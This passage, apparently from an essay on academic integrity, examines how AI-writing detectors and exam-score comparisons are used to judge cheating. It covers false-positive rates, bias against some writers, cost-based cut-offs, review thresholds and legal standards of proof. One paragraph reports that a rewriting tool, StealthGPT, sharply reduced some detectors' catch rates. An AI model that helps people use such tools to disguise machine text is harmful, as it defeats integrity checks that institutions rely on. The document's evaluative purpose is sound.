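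Pangram flagged 2.1% of the recent chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of the recent theology abstracts. It flagged none of the older theology abstracts, though it should have flagged some if it mistook theological prose for machine writing. Unrecorded AI use therefore seems a likelier main cause of the difference than a fixed bias against theology. A change in how theologians write could have the same effect, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

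Even if reviewers knew how a text was produced, they would still have to decide whether it counts as cheating. Karr and colleagues asked a language model to improve the prose of each original abstract. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones, and GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The ideas were still the human author's, and whether such help is allowed depends on the institution's rules. Schnell writes that an accuser must establish a chain of claims: the text resembles machine writing, a machine produced it, this student used the machine, and the use broke a rule. A detector can provide evidence for the first two.

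Closing a case seldom shows whether the candidate cheated. Bassett and colleagues argue that an outsider cannot normally confirm whether a student used AI, and that the usual checks depend on the original suspicion. A marker who has seen a flag looks for words thought typical of AI and finds them, because people use those words too. The LSU student's account suggests that even an admission does not prove the flag was right.

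Existing evaluations provide some basis for estimating how often detectors falsely flag students, although Bassett and colleagues conclude that they provide none. Isley and colleagues studied applicants who wrote for the same programme, largely to the same prompts, before and after ChatGPT. The writing from before ChatGPT provides a fair, if ageing, test of how often GPTZero flags honest applicants. An institution could update this test by collecting supervised writing from its current students.

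### When the average does not fit the candidate

An average false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose the hypothetical system wrongly flags 5% of honest candidates in a group of 1,000 but only about 0.56% of honest candidates among the other 9,000. The average is still 1%. If 2% of candidates cheat in both groups and the system catches 80% of them, it flags 16 cheaters and 49 honest candidates in the smaller group, and 144 cheaters and 49 honest candidates in the larger one. About three-quarters of the flags in the smaller group are therefore wrong, compared with about a quarter in the larger group.

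Concern about such differences goes back to a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues, who tested seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays by non-native English speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of these essays on average, but judged essays by American eighth graders almost perfectly. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average fell to 11.6%, so AI editing made the essays look more human to the detectors. Liang and colleagues traced much of the problem to perplexity, which is often low in second-language writing. The experiment is historically important, but its figures come from detectors that are now three years old.

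Later results conflict. Jiang and colleagues built detectors for essays from the GRE, a test for graduate school, and found no evidence of bias against non-native writers. Isley and colleagues found no difference in false positives for international applicants either. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites an analysis by the vendor Turnitin, which reported a significant difference only for texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words. But *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites research in which sixteen systems flagged essays by learners of English more often than other essays, and an audit by Jabarian and Imas in which open systems flagged up to 78% of human text.

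Much of the conflict may come from the choice of detector. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared 135,389 academic documents by non-native writers with versions corrected by professional editors. The documents came from Wordvice, an editing company where one of the researchers works. The study tested 13 publicly available research detectors, which did not include the commercial products in Epoch's test. On documents written before ChatGPT, the detectors' false-positive rates ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%. A detector that flags every human text has a likelihood ratio of at most 1, so its flag is no evidence of AI use.

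Because each pair had the same author and content, Park and colleagues could isolate the effect of style. After the English was polished, the false-positive rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6% for the detector MAGE but rose from 25.2% to 31.6% for another, Fast-DetectGPT. Editing changed scores enough to matter in practice for only seven of the 13 detectors.

Sometimes native speakers are the group at risk of false flags. *Amplifying, Not Learning*, a 2026 paper on detectors trained on labelled examples, found that essays by learners of English were clearly distinguishable from machine text, but formal essays by native speakers still drew false flags from every type of model it examined. An institution cannot infer the risk to its own students from a general statement that detectors are biased or fair, so it has to test the product it uses on the kinds of writers and assignments it has.

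### Garland's case that false accusations are unavoidable

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that even an ideal detector would wrongly accuse some students. Earlier theory compared machine text with a single known pattern of human writing. But a university has thousands of students who write differently, and someone assessing an essay usually does not know how its author normally writes, so the detector has to apply one rule to all of them.

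The argument uses a measure called total variation distance. For any set of possible texts, a student and a machine each have some probability of producing a text in that set. The distance is the largest gap between these two probabilities across all sets. It is 0 if the student and the machine are equally likely to produce any given text, and 1 if no text could come from both.

The texts that a detector would flag are one such set. Suppose the detector flags 80% of machine texts and a particular student's writing is at a distance of 0.05 from the machine's. At least 75% of that student's honest essays must then fall in the flagged set as well. In general:

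student's false-positive rate ≥ share of machine texts flagged − distance

If 10% of students are within 0.05 of the machine, the average false-positive rate across all students is at least 0.10 × 0.75, or 7.5%, which is 750 wrong flags for every 10,000 honest essays. By the same inequality, if a university insists that no student face a false-positive rate above 1%, and its closest student is at 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6% of machine texts.

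The mathematics is sound if the detector has only one finished text to go on, each text comes wholly from a student or wholly from a machine, and the machine's way of writing is fixed. Most importantly, some students must write very much like the machine. Garland acknowledges that nobody has measured how many do, and offers the figures as an illustration, but still considers 5% to 20% plausible at diverse universities, partly because the detectors of 2023 flagged so many TOEFL essays. That inference is weak because, as Garland says when discussing how to estimate the distance between two kinds of text, they may be separable even if early detectors failed to separate them.

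Low measured error rates are evidence against a large overlap. If a detector catches nearly all plainly prompted machine text and wrongly flags at most 0.6% of human text, Garland's inequality implies that at most about 0.6% of the writers could be within 0.05 of the machine. Epoch's results for Pangram and GPTZero are compatible with those rates. Epoch's professional authors may be unusually distinctive, but the master's applicants were a more ordinary group, many of them international, and GPTZero flagged almost none of their essays from before ChatGPT. For personal or discursive texts of several hundred words, the overlap is probably much smaller than in Garland's example.

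Human and machine writing may overlap more in other settings. Garland expects this when students must all summarise the same article in 500 words, because the task leaves them little room to differ. The overlap also grows when a machine imitates a student's style. In Epoch's test, detectors missed more machine text when it imitated a student, but they made no more false accusations, because the human passages and default settings stayed the same.

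Knowing how a student writes would help less than the argument first suggests, because the inequality holds for each individual student, whether or not the assessor knows their style. If earlier essays showed that a student writes like a machine, the university could stop using the detector on that student, but it would then also stop catching them if they cheated. To do better, it needs other evidence, such as drafts or an oral examination, which Garland also recommends.

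Schnell shows that a detector could be error-free only if machines could not produce any text that a person might write, so any overlap between human and machine writing rules out a perfect detector. Such proofs don't establish whether a real detector accuses one honest student in ten or one in a million. Garland therefore proposes that a university test a detector on confirmed human work before using it, record the false-positive rate for each group of students and type of assignment, and use it only where the results are acceptable.

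### What a collapse in exam scores can prove

An institution might compare unsupervised results with supervised ones instead of using text detectors. Roberto Serrano, an economics professor at Brown University, made this comparison in spring 2026. His 86 students averaged 96 out of 100 on a take-home midterm. He then announced a supervised final, and 27 students dropped the course or skipped the exam. The remaining 59 averaged 48.8. Serrano concluded that at least 50 students had used AI on the midterm, while others attributed the lower scores to anxiety, a harder final or the difference in format.

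Chad Topaz and Utsav Bahl examined these explanations in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, using published, anonymised scores for the 59 students. They reasoned that anxiety or a harder exam should lower most scores by similar amounts, leaving the stronger students ahead. Their models of the innocent explanations predicted a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.7 between the two exams. The actual correlation was 0.06, so students' midterm scores barely predicted their final exam scores.

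Topaz and Bahl repeatedly shuffled the final scores among the students to check whether chance could explain so weak a link. The correlation in the real data looked no different from the correlations after shuffling. With 59 students, the test would often miss a weak link, but it would find one of the predicted strength more than 90% of the time. In 2,000 simulated classes, everyone's score fell by about the same amount, with ordinary day-to-day variation. None of these classes had both a correlation as low as the real class's and changes in score that varied as widely.

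This is strong evidence that something disrupted the relationship between scores on the two exams. Widespread use of AI would do that, and so would a final that tested largely different knowledge. When Topaz and Bahl simulated honest classes whose two exams tested unrelated things, 41% of the classes were at least as extreme as the Brown class on both measures. One instructor wrote both exams for the same course, which makes unrelated content less plausible, but the scores alone are not enough to distinguish between the explanations.

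They are weaker still as evidence against an individual. Of the 59 students, 57 had scores that differed by ten points or more. A large drop was so common that it cannot distinguish the students who cheated from any who did not, and its likelihood ratio within the class is probably close to 1. Topaz and Bahl also fitted a model that placed 96.5% of its weight on unrelated pairs of scores. They warn against reading this as the share of students who cheated, because the average weight ranged from 16% to 85% in simulated classes with no cheating.

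They declined to calculate a probability of cheating for each student and concluded that the scores alone cannot justify sanctioning anyone. The scores do give reason to doubt that the midterm measured what the class knew. Serrano cancelled it for everyone and based 80% of the course grade on the final.

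## How unequal costs set the cut-offs

After estimating how likely a candidate is to have cheated, an institution must decide how high that probability has to be before it acts. This cut-off depends on how bad each mistake would be. Condemning an honest candidate is usually worse than missing a cheat, for the reasons already given, and a short calculation gives the cut-off from how much worse it is.

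### The cut-off for a single decision

Let p be the probability that the candidate cheated, C_FP the cost of a finding against an honest candidate (a false positive), and C_FN the cost of clearing a candidate who cheated (a false negative). We assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing and that the institution must either find against the candidate or clear them.

A finding is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Clearing the candidate is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. The finding is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN, which is the same as:

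p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a false finding is ten times as bad as a missed cheat, the cut-off is 10 ÷ 11, or 0.91. If it is 99 times as bad, the cut-off is 0.99. If the two are equally bad, it is 0.5. The invented cost ratios for three possible responses to a doubtful result give very different cut-offs:

| Response | Cost ratio | Act if the probability of cheating exceeds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Free retest | 0.1 | 0.09 |
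| Cancelled result | 3 | 0.75 |
| Finding of misconduct | 20 | 0.95 |

A flagged candidate in the invented cohort has a 62% probability of having cheated. Under these ratios, that is more than enough to justify asking for a retest, but not enough to cancel the result, let alone to find misconduct.

Researchers in several fields have reached this rule separately. In computer science, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives it for software that sorts cases into two classes. Elkan notes that the costs need not be in money, and that it can be rational to act as if the less likely possibility were true. For instance, a bank may refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate, and an examining body may ask someone who is probably honest to retake a test.

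The law professor John Kaplan proposed the same rule for juries in 1968. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* gives his formula as P > 1 ÷ (1 + Dg ÷ Di), where Dg is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di the harm of convicting an innocent one. Multiplying the top and bottom by Di gives the formula above.

Signal detection theory expresses the rule in terms of the strength of the evidence. The likelihood ratio must exceed the cost ratio multiplied by the odds, before the evidence came in, that the candidate was honest. With a base rate of 2% those odds are 49 to 1, so at a cost ratio of 10 the evidence needs a likelihood ratio above 490. The flag in the invented cohort has a ratio of only 80. *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (Kaplow, 2013) shows that many legal rules can take this form, which makes rules from different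 areas of law easier to compare.

Correct decisions have costs as well, since a hearing takes up people's time even when the candidate did cheat. Elkan's general formula therefore defines C_FP as the amount by which condemning an honest candidate is worse than clearing them, and C_FN as the amount by which clearing a cheat is worse than condemning them. C_FN can be negative. If expelling a student for copying one sentence does more harm than letting the matter go, the university should never expel anyone for it, however certain it is of the facts.

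It is also easy to count a cost twice. Elkan found such a mistake in a well-known set of German credit data. Its cost table listed a cost for refusing a good borrower but none for refusing a bad one, although the bank has the same money after either refusal. An examining body would make a similar mistake if it counted a lost licence as a cost of 10 when it wrongly condemned someone, and the kept licence as a benefit of 10 when it rightly cleared them. With C_FN at 1, this would double the cost ratio to 20 and raise the cut-off from 0.91 to 0.95.

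### A third option: referral to a person

Institutions can usually refer a flagged candidate to a reviewer instead of condemning or clearing them on the spot. Referral corresponds to what researchers call the reject option, in which a pattern-recognition system declines to classify a case. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a system should do this. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states his rule in general form: the system should decline whenever the expected cost of its answer is at least as high as the cost of declining.

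Let r be the cost of a referral, which includes the reviewer's time and whatever the candidate suffers while waiting. Suppose that the reviewer always discovers the truth. No real reviewer does, but the assumption keeps the first calculation simple, and we will have to drop it when we consider the evidence about reviewers.

Referral then costs r whether or not the candidate cheated. It is cheaper than clearing the candidate at once if r is less than p × C_FN, which means that p is above r ÷ C_FN. It is cheaper than an immediate finding if r is less than (1 − p) × C_FP, which means that p is below 1 − r ÷ C_FP. The review range lies between these two limits:

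r ÷ C_FN < p < 1 − r ÷ C_FP

Take a cost of 100 for a false finding, 10 for a missed cheat and 1 for a referral. The range runs from 1 ÷ 10 to 1 − 1 ÷ 100, or from 0.10 to 0.99. Three candidates illustrate it:

| Probability of cheating | Expected cost of clearing | Expected cost of a finding | Cost of referral |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 95 | 1 |
| 0.62 | 6.2 | 38 | 1 |
| 0.995 | 9.95 | 0.5 | 1 |

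Without a reviewer, the same costs give a single cut-off of 0.91. With one, the institution needs a cut-off of 0.10 for flagging a case and another of 0.99 for deciding it without a person. If it used 0.91 for both, it would clear candidates between 0.10 and 0.91 and condemn those between 0.91 and 0.99, when a reviewer should have looked at both groups.

Nine out of ten candidates with a 0.10 probability of cheating are honest, so a well-set flag will often be wrong. That is acceptable only because a flag leads to nothing worse than a review. Someone who treats a flag as an accusation is using a cut-off designed for a much milder consequence.

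In the invented cohort, the AI rightly flags 160 candidates who cheated and wrongly flags 98 who were honest. Of these, 120 of the 160 cheats and 10 of the 98 honest candidates have very high scores.

| Policy | False findings | Missed cheats | Referrals | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear everyone | 0 | 200 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Condemn everyone with a flag | 98 | 40 | 0 | 10,200 |
| Condemn only those with very high scores | 10 | 80 | 0 | 1,800 |
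| Refer everyone with a flag | 0 | 40 | 258 | 658 |
| Refer all 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Treating every flag as proof of guilt does five times as much harm as having no detection system. Using the same flags only to refer cases to a perfect reviewer cuts the total harm by two-thirds.

If the reviewer is perfect, C_FP, the cost of condemning an honest candidate, affects only the upper limit of the review range. It helps determine when a candidate can be condemned without review, but not how much suspicion is needed to start one. Suppose a licensing body considers a missed cheat as bad as a false finding and sets both costs at 100. Its review range then runs from 0.01 to 0.99, so it sends many more candidates to a reviewer but condemns nobody on weaker evidence than before. Wider review is a better response to the danger of licensing an unqualified surgeon than a lower standard for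 findings.

A higher referral cost r narrows the range from both ends. If an institution holds every flagged candidate's result for weeks and the true value of r is 5, the range shrinks to between 0.50 and 0.95. When r exceeds about 9.1, the range disappears, because deciding at once then always has a lower expected cost than referral. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) makes the general point that declining to decide can be worthwhile only if it costs less than an error. An institution that wants to flag many candidates for review therefore has to make its reviews quick and harmless.

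Above 0.99 the calculation favours an automated verdict, but few systems could be shown to reach that level. In a cohort where 2% cheat, a probability of 0.99 requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 4,850. A system that catches 80% of cheats would therefore have to flag fewer than one honest candidate in 6,000. To be 95% confident of that, a tester would need about 18,000 sessions known to be honest with no false flags, far more than the 495 human passages in Epoch AI's test of text detectors.

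### Fixing the false-positive rate first

An institution can instead choose the highest false-positive rate it will tolerate and then catch as many cheats as that limit allows. This resembles the approach to statistical testing that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed in the 1930s. *The False Discovery Rate for Statistical Pattern Recognition* (2009) contrasts their approach with the Bayesian one behind cost-based rules.

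Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, apply a limit on the false-positive rate to detectors of machine-written text and call it a policy cap. Chicago Booth Review's *How Institutions Can Avoid Making False Claims of AI Use* describes the steps. The institution picks its cap, finds the cut-off score that keeps the detector within it, and then checks whether the detector still catches enough machine text to be worth using. This lets the institution compare products whose scores mean different things, because a false-positive rate of 0.5% means the same for all of them.

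Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020. About half were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blogs, résumés, and reviews of products and restaurants. They had four language models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each write a set of passages on the same topics and of similar length. They then ran three commercial detectors and a free one, RoBERTa, trained on output from the much older GPT-2. The table gives the share of machine text that each detector missed, from the easiest of the four models to the hardest.

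| Detector | Missed at a cap of 0.5% | Missed at a cap of 1% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.35% | 0.05–0.3% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | over 99% | over 99% |

Jabarian and Imas conclude that only Pangram can meet a strict cap on false flags and still detect machine text. GPTZero went from catching nearly all machine text to catching none when the cap fell from 1% to 0.5%. It flagged about 0.7% of the human passages at every cut-off between 0.1 and 0.9, so its scores apparently bunch at the two ends of the scale. No cut-off could remove only some of those false flags. Getting below 0.5% required a cut-off so high that the detector flagged nothing.

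GPTZero exceeded the cap by only about five passages, since its false-positive rate of 0.7% is about 14 passages out of 1,992 and the cap allowed nine. With so few cases, its actual false-positive rate on such texts could be anywhere between about 0.4% and 1.2%, and the lower part of that range would satisfy the cap. The sample is too small to test the strictest cap in the study, 0.01%, because one passage is already 0.05% of it. Jabarian and Imas also appear to have set the cut-offs on the same passages they used to count errors, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new texts.

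The miss rates in the table are for undisguised machine text. When Jabarian and Imas ran the machine passages through StealthGPT, a program that rewrites text to evade detection, GPTZero missed 26% to 77% of them, depending on the model and the type of text, even at a cut-off chosen to suit it. Pangram missed at most 5%. The study has not been peer reviewed, the language models it used are more than a year old, and it includes no student essays. It is still a good example of how to choose a detector, and a university could repeat it with its own students' writing.

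A cap and a cost-based rule can lead to different choices because only the latter depends on how many candidates cheat. Imagine a detector with two settings and no human review. The strict setting catches 60% of cheats and condemns 0.1% of honest candidates, and the loose one catches 80% and condemns 1%. With costs of 100 and 10 as before, the totals for 10,000 candidates are:

| Share who cheat | Strict setting | Loose setting |
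|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 1,780 | 10,200 |
| 50% | 20,500 | 15,000 |

The cost-based rule favours the strict setting until about 31% of candidates cheat, and the loose setting above that. A cap tends to be too lax where cheating is rare and too strict where it is common. A cap of 1% would permit the loose setting in both cohorts, so an institution that wanted to catch as many cheats as its cap allowed would choose it in both. Where 2% cheat, that would be far worse than doing nothing. A cap of 0.5% would rule out the loose setting even where half the candidates cheat.

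There is still a good argument for the cap. Under the cost-based rule, an honest candidate in the second cohort has ten times the risk of a false finding as one in the first, only because other people cheated. Many would call that unfair, and a cap prevents it. A cap also works when nobody knows the base rate, as is usual. An institution could combine the two methods by capping the risk to any honest candidate and setting a stricter cut-off wherever the estimated costs justify one.

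A cap still has to account for how many pieces of work the detector will check. A university that checks 300,000 essays a year under a cap of 0.5% can expect up to 1,500 false flags. That may be tolerable if each one leads to a short review, but not if each one leads to a disciplinary charge.

### Why a cut-off may not hold in use

The calculations so far assume that a cut-off performs the same in use as in testing. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, 2026) examines this assumption for writing in Kazakh, which several leading commercial detectors do not list as supported. Ozaman collected 3,811 human-written passages from before ChatGPT, taken from encyclopedias, news, general web pages and educational sites, and used nine systems to produce 5,597 machine-written, translated or mixed passages.

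One detector that Ozaman trained on this material gave a randomly chosen machine passage a higher score than a randomly chosen human passage 99.8% of the time. Ozaman found that this ranking carried over to human writing the detector had not seen before, but that the default cut-off of 0.5 did not, since it flagged 7.6% of the unseen human passages.

He then reset the cut-off using 391 human passages on topics not covered in the detector's training data. The false-positive rate on the test passages fell to 0.8%, and the detector still caught 98.8% of machine text from the models it was trained on. But its detection rate for passages from KazLLM, a model built in Kazakhstan, fell from 86% to 47%. A new cut-off that protects honest writers can therefore miss much more cheating with some models than with others.

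Even a freshly set cut-off is uncertain. An institution that uses 391 honest passages to set a cut-off with a 1% false-positive rate is relying on the four or so that score highest. Ozaman calculates that the true rate would usually lie between 0.4% and 2.6%. In a cohort of 10,000 with few cheats, that would mean between about 40 and 260 false flags.

Text length also affects false flags. When Ozaman cut human passages to their first 50 words, the detector flagged 24.4% of them at the default cut-off. The machine texts in its training data tended to be shorter than the human ones, so shortness counted as evidence of machine writing. Separate cut-offs for short texts reduced these false flags but also let more short machine texts through.

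Changing the cut-off cannot fix a detector whose scores carry no information about whether a human or a machine wrote the text. Ozaman tested five free, English-trained detectors on Kazakh passages, and one flagged 81% of those written by humans. When he reset the cut-offs to a 1% false-positive rate, none caught more than 1.3% of the machine text. His error rates are rough because about a third of the human passages in a sample he rechecked were broken, padded with web clutter or apparently machine-translated. None of the 391 passages used to reset the cut-offs came from educational sites, so the rates for student writing are the least certain.

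Changing which labels count as a flag can also shift a cut-off, even if the scores stay the same. GPTZero and Pangram sort texts into "AI", "human" and "mixed", and GPTZero also gives a confidence level. Isley and colleagues applied different definitions of a flag to admissions essays from before ChatGPT. The ranges cover the three admissions cycles.

| What counts as a flag | Honest essays with a flag | Honest applicants with at least one flag |
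|---|---:|---:|
| GPTZero "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

Including "mixed" essays and accepting lower confidence together raised GPTZero's false-positive rate about tenfold in the first two cycles. Including the "mixed" label alone did the same for Pangram. An administrator might reasonably include that label, since the programme also banned partial AI use. Whether the wider definition is acceptable depends on how common AI use is. GPTZero's wider definition flagged 53.7% of essays in the 2025 cycle, so a false-positive rate of 1.6% would make at most 3% of those flags wrong. In a pool where only 2% of essays involved AI, the same rate would make 44% of the flags wrong even if the detector caught every case.

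Isley and colleagues also removed headers, essay prompts and formatting marks left over from converting the applications to text. This changed the label of 1,015 essays (2.7%), 865 of them from AI to non-AI. A university that uploads essays with the assignment question still at the top may therefore find that the detector performs differently than it did in testing.

*To do or not to do* (2021) points out that the cost-based formula also requires calibrated probabilities, not scores that merely rank cases. Few detection scores meet this requirement. A score is calibrated if, among all sessions with a score of 0.95, 95% really involved cheating. Even a calibrated score is accurate only for the mix of cases on which the developers trained the system. Suppose that about 9% of the training samples came from cheats, as with Duolingo's typing model, and that a session gets a calibrated score of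 0.95. If only 2% of candidates cheat where an institution uses the model, the probability for that session is about 80%, using Elkan's method for adjusting to a new base rate. That is too low for a finding at a cost ratio of 10, although a probability of 95% would be high enough.

Developers can choose cut-offs by trial instead of relying on exact probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method that uses a system's measured error rates to find the two ends of the review range that give the lowest total cost. The method needs cases where the truth is known, which are hard to obtain for cheating. Trial may also show that no cut-off is good enough. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) reports this result for an early filter for malicious edits. Once a false positive cost more than 30 times as much as a false negative, the best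 cut-off by trial was 1, the top of the scale, and the filter no longer separated good edits from bad ones.

Finally, an institution may have too few reviewers for the cut-off it has calculated. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) builds such limits into the choice of cut-off. In the invented cohort, the 258 flags need about 65 hours of review at 15 minutes a case. If the institution can review only 100 cases, it should take them from the very high scores, where 92% are cheats, and clear everyone else. The total cost then rises from 658 to about 1,180. If it instead treats the 158 unreviewed flags as proven, it finds about 90 honest candidates guilty and the cost rises to about 9,500.

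Whoever sets the staffing budget then also sets the cut-off. The same session might be reviewed in a quiet week but not in a busy one, which is hard to defend to candidates. This is still much better than treating flags as verdicts because reviewers have a backlog.

### Whether such costs can be put in numbers

Nobody can measure how many missed cheats equal one ruined career, and critics object that a formula makes a moral judgement look like a technical one. Lawyers have argued about this for decades. *Decision Theory and Standards of Proof* (1981) describes a dispute between Kaplan and the constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe, and notes that some consider mathematical precision incompatible with values central to the legal system. According to Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020), courts discourage attempts to define "reasonable doubt" at all.

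Kaplan considered why judges do not tell jurors to convict above a probability of, say, 0.995. One reason was how it would sound, since the judge would be openly accepting that one conviction in 200 may be wrong. Another was that the right number varies with the crime and even with the defendant. Software can vary the threshold in this way, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) mentions using a separate one for every record. An examining body should be careful about going that far. If the cut-off depended on how much each candidate stood to lose, a student with a scholarship would have more protection than a student without one who had written the same essay. The body can avoid this by varying the cut-off with the penalty instead.

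An institution's cut-off implies how bad it considers a false finding relative to a missed cheat, even if it never states a ratio. An institution that makes findings only above 0.95 is treating a false finding as 19 times as bad as a missed cheat. Choosing between settings also implies a ratio. In the cohort where 2% cheat, moving from the strict to the loose setting catches 40 more cheats and condemns 88 more honest candidates. That makes sense only if a false finding is less than half as bad as a missed cheat, and few people who chose a 1% cap would say they believe that.

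The ratio often need not be exact. At a 62% probability of cheating, a finding is justified only if a false finding is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a missed cheat. People who put the ratio at 5 and people who put it at 50 can therefore agree that the flag is not enough. They would disagree about a candidate at 90%, because their cut-offs are 83% and 98%. The choice of ratio matters in that case, and the sensible course is to look for more evidence, which a referral makes possible.

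Deciding what to include in the costs is harder. One concern about Kaplan's approach in the MIT notes is that it might recommend convicting someone known to be innocent. The formula above never does so, because a finding against a candidate who certainly did not cheat costs C_FP and clearing them costs nothing. But if an examining body believed that punishing one candidate would deter a hundred others, and subtracted that benefit from C_FP, a large enough benefit would make the formula recommend a finding against a candidate known to be innocent. The body has to leave that benefit out because using an innocent person in this way is wrong, which no estimate of the costs can show.

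## Why a flag does not count as a finding of misconduct

A flagged candidate in the invented cohort has a 62% probability of having cheated, which is too low to justify a finding when weighed against the harm a mistake would do. A more accurate system could overcome that objection, but many lawyers and philosophers would refuse to treat a flag as a finding even if 99% of flags were right. Their reasons concern proof, the candidate's chance to answer the accusation, and responsibility for the decision.

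### Evidence about this candidate

In the argument from proof, a finding is a statement that a particular person did a particular thing, and evidence supports it only if connected to what that person did. On this view, a flag cannot support a finding because it only places the candidate in a group whose members often cheat, however large the share of cheats in that group.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave the best-known illustration in 1977. At a rodeo that issues no tickets, 499 people pay at the gate, but the organisers count 1,000 in the seats, so 501 must have got in without paying. The organisers sue one spectator and have no other evidence against him. There is a 50.1% probability that he did not pay, which seems to satisfy the civil courts' standard of "more likely than not", yet most people think he should win. If he lost, the organisers could sue all 1,000 spectators in turn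 and win every case, including 499 against people who had paid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes such puzzles as a key challenge to the view that legal proof is a matter of probability.

The 258 flagged candidates are in a similar position. Each is more likely than not to have cheated, so a panel that treated the standard of proof as only a matter of probability could find them all guilty, including the 98 who are honest.

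Thomson (1986) tried to identify what is missing in such cases. In her example, a cab causes an accident in a town where the Red Cab company runs 60% of the cabs, and nobody saw which company's cab it was. She argued that a court needs individualised evidence. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on her paper, this is evidence with a close causal connection to the alleged fact. If a witness correctly reports a red cab, the red cab caused the report, but Red Cab's share would be 60% whichever company's cab caused the accident.

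*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) proposes a different test, called sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not hold it if it were false. The paper compares two cases. In one, an eyewitness who is about 70% reliable says that a bus belongs to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, the evidence is that the company owns 70% of the buses in town. Courts accept the testimony but not the market share. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, but the market share would have been the same.

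Both tests exclude some evidence about cheating. For instance, Isley and colleagues found a high share of flagged essays among international applicants, but that share would be the same whether or not a particular applicant had written her own essay.

One objection is that courts convict people on DNA matches, which are also statistical. A laboratory may report that one unrelated person in a million would match by chance. Ross's *Recent Work on the Proof Paradox* treats DNA evidence as one of the practical questions that make these puzzles matter. Detector scores also pass both tests better than the rodeo comparison suggests. A candidate who copies produces the typing rhythm that the software measures, just as a culprit leaves DNA at the scene. If the candidate had composed the answer herself, the rhythm would probably have been different and the score lower.

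This objection refutes the claim that a flag shows only that someone belongs to a suspicious class. But coincidence still explains most flags more often than it explains a DNA match. Even DNA can mislead when police search a large database. If the chance of a coincidental match is one in a million, a search of ten million people produces about ten innocent matches, so investigators need other evidence connecting a suspect with the crime. A testing organisation that screens every session is also searching a database, and in the invented cohort the chance of a coincidental match is one in a hundred.

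Evidence also differs in how close it comes to the act that the rules forbid:

| Evidence | What else could explain it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| High essay score | A predictable style; permitted editing software | Who used a machine, and whether the rules allowed it |
| High keystroke score | Composing whole sentences mentally before typing; an injured hand | Where the text came from |
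| Phone visible on video | A calculator or another dark object; someone else's phone | Whether the candidate used it, if the rule requires use |

How much an essay score reveals about AI use depends on the writer. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages in Epoch AI's test, so a flag against one of those writers would be fairly strong evidence. Students whose own prose resembles a machine's would score high whether or not they used AI, and a reviewer cannot tell from the score which kind of student wrote the essay. A keystroke score is more direct evidence because it is based on a record of the writing as it happens. Video of a phone is the most direct of the three. Many exams forbid candidates to have a phone within reach, so the video shows the breach itself, and the candidate can look at the same image as the reviewer and dispute what it shows.

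Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, criticises the rodeo example because legal proceedings start with a specified act, not with a person who may have done some vaguely specified wrong. This is relevant to how institutions write their accusations. A candidate can reply to "You typed your second answer from another text" because it specifies an act, whereas "Your session received a high risk score" does not, especially if the score combines gaze, noise and typing.

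It is less obvious why a legal system whose only aim is to make few errors should care about sensitivity. Enoch and colleagues did not think sensitivity or knowledge had legal value in itself, and *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, a later paper by the same group, calls the contrary view knowledge-fetishism. In *Sense and “Sensitivity”*, Enoch and Fisher focus on the incentives that evidence creates. If the organisers can win against a spectator whether or not he paid, he has little reason to pay. Similarly, a student whose style triggers the detector whatever she does gains no protection by writing her own essays. This seems the best reason to insist on evidence that responds to what the candidate did. It counts against a score that would have been just as high for honest work, but it does not rule out all scores.

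### The candidate's chance to answer

Even good evidence can have an innocent explanation that only the candidate knows. Marta might have rehearsed her answer in her head before typing it without a pause, or a condition that affects her hands might explain her typing rhythm. The software has no record of either. Anyone who wants to get the case right therefore has to ask her, and asking is useful only if she is able to answer.

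A flagged student needs to be told what she is accused of doing, when it happened and which rule it broke, early enough to collect drafts or a doctor's letter. She also needs the evidence. If the institution gives her a score but withholds the recording, the cut-off for a flag and the known error rates, she can do little except deny the charge. An appeal should go to someone who took no part in the first decision, because people find it hard to see mistakes in a judgement they have already defended.

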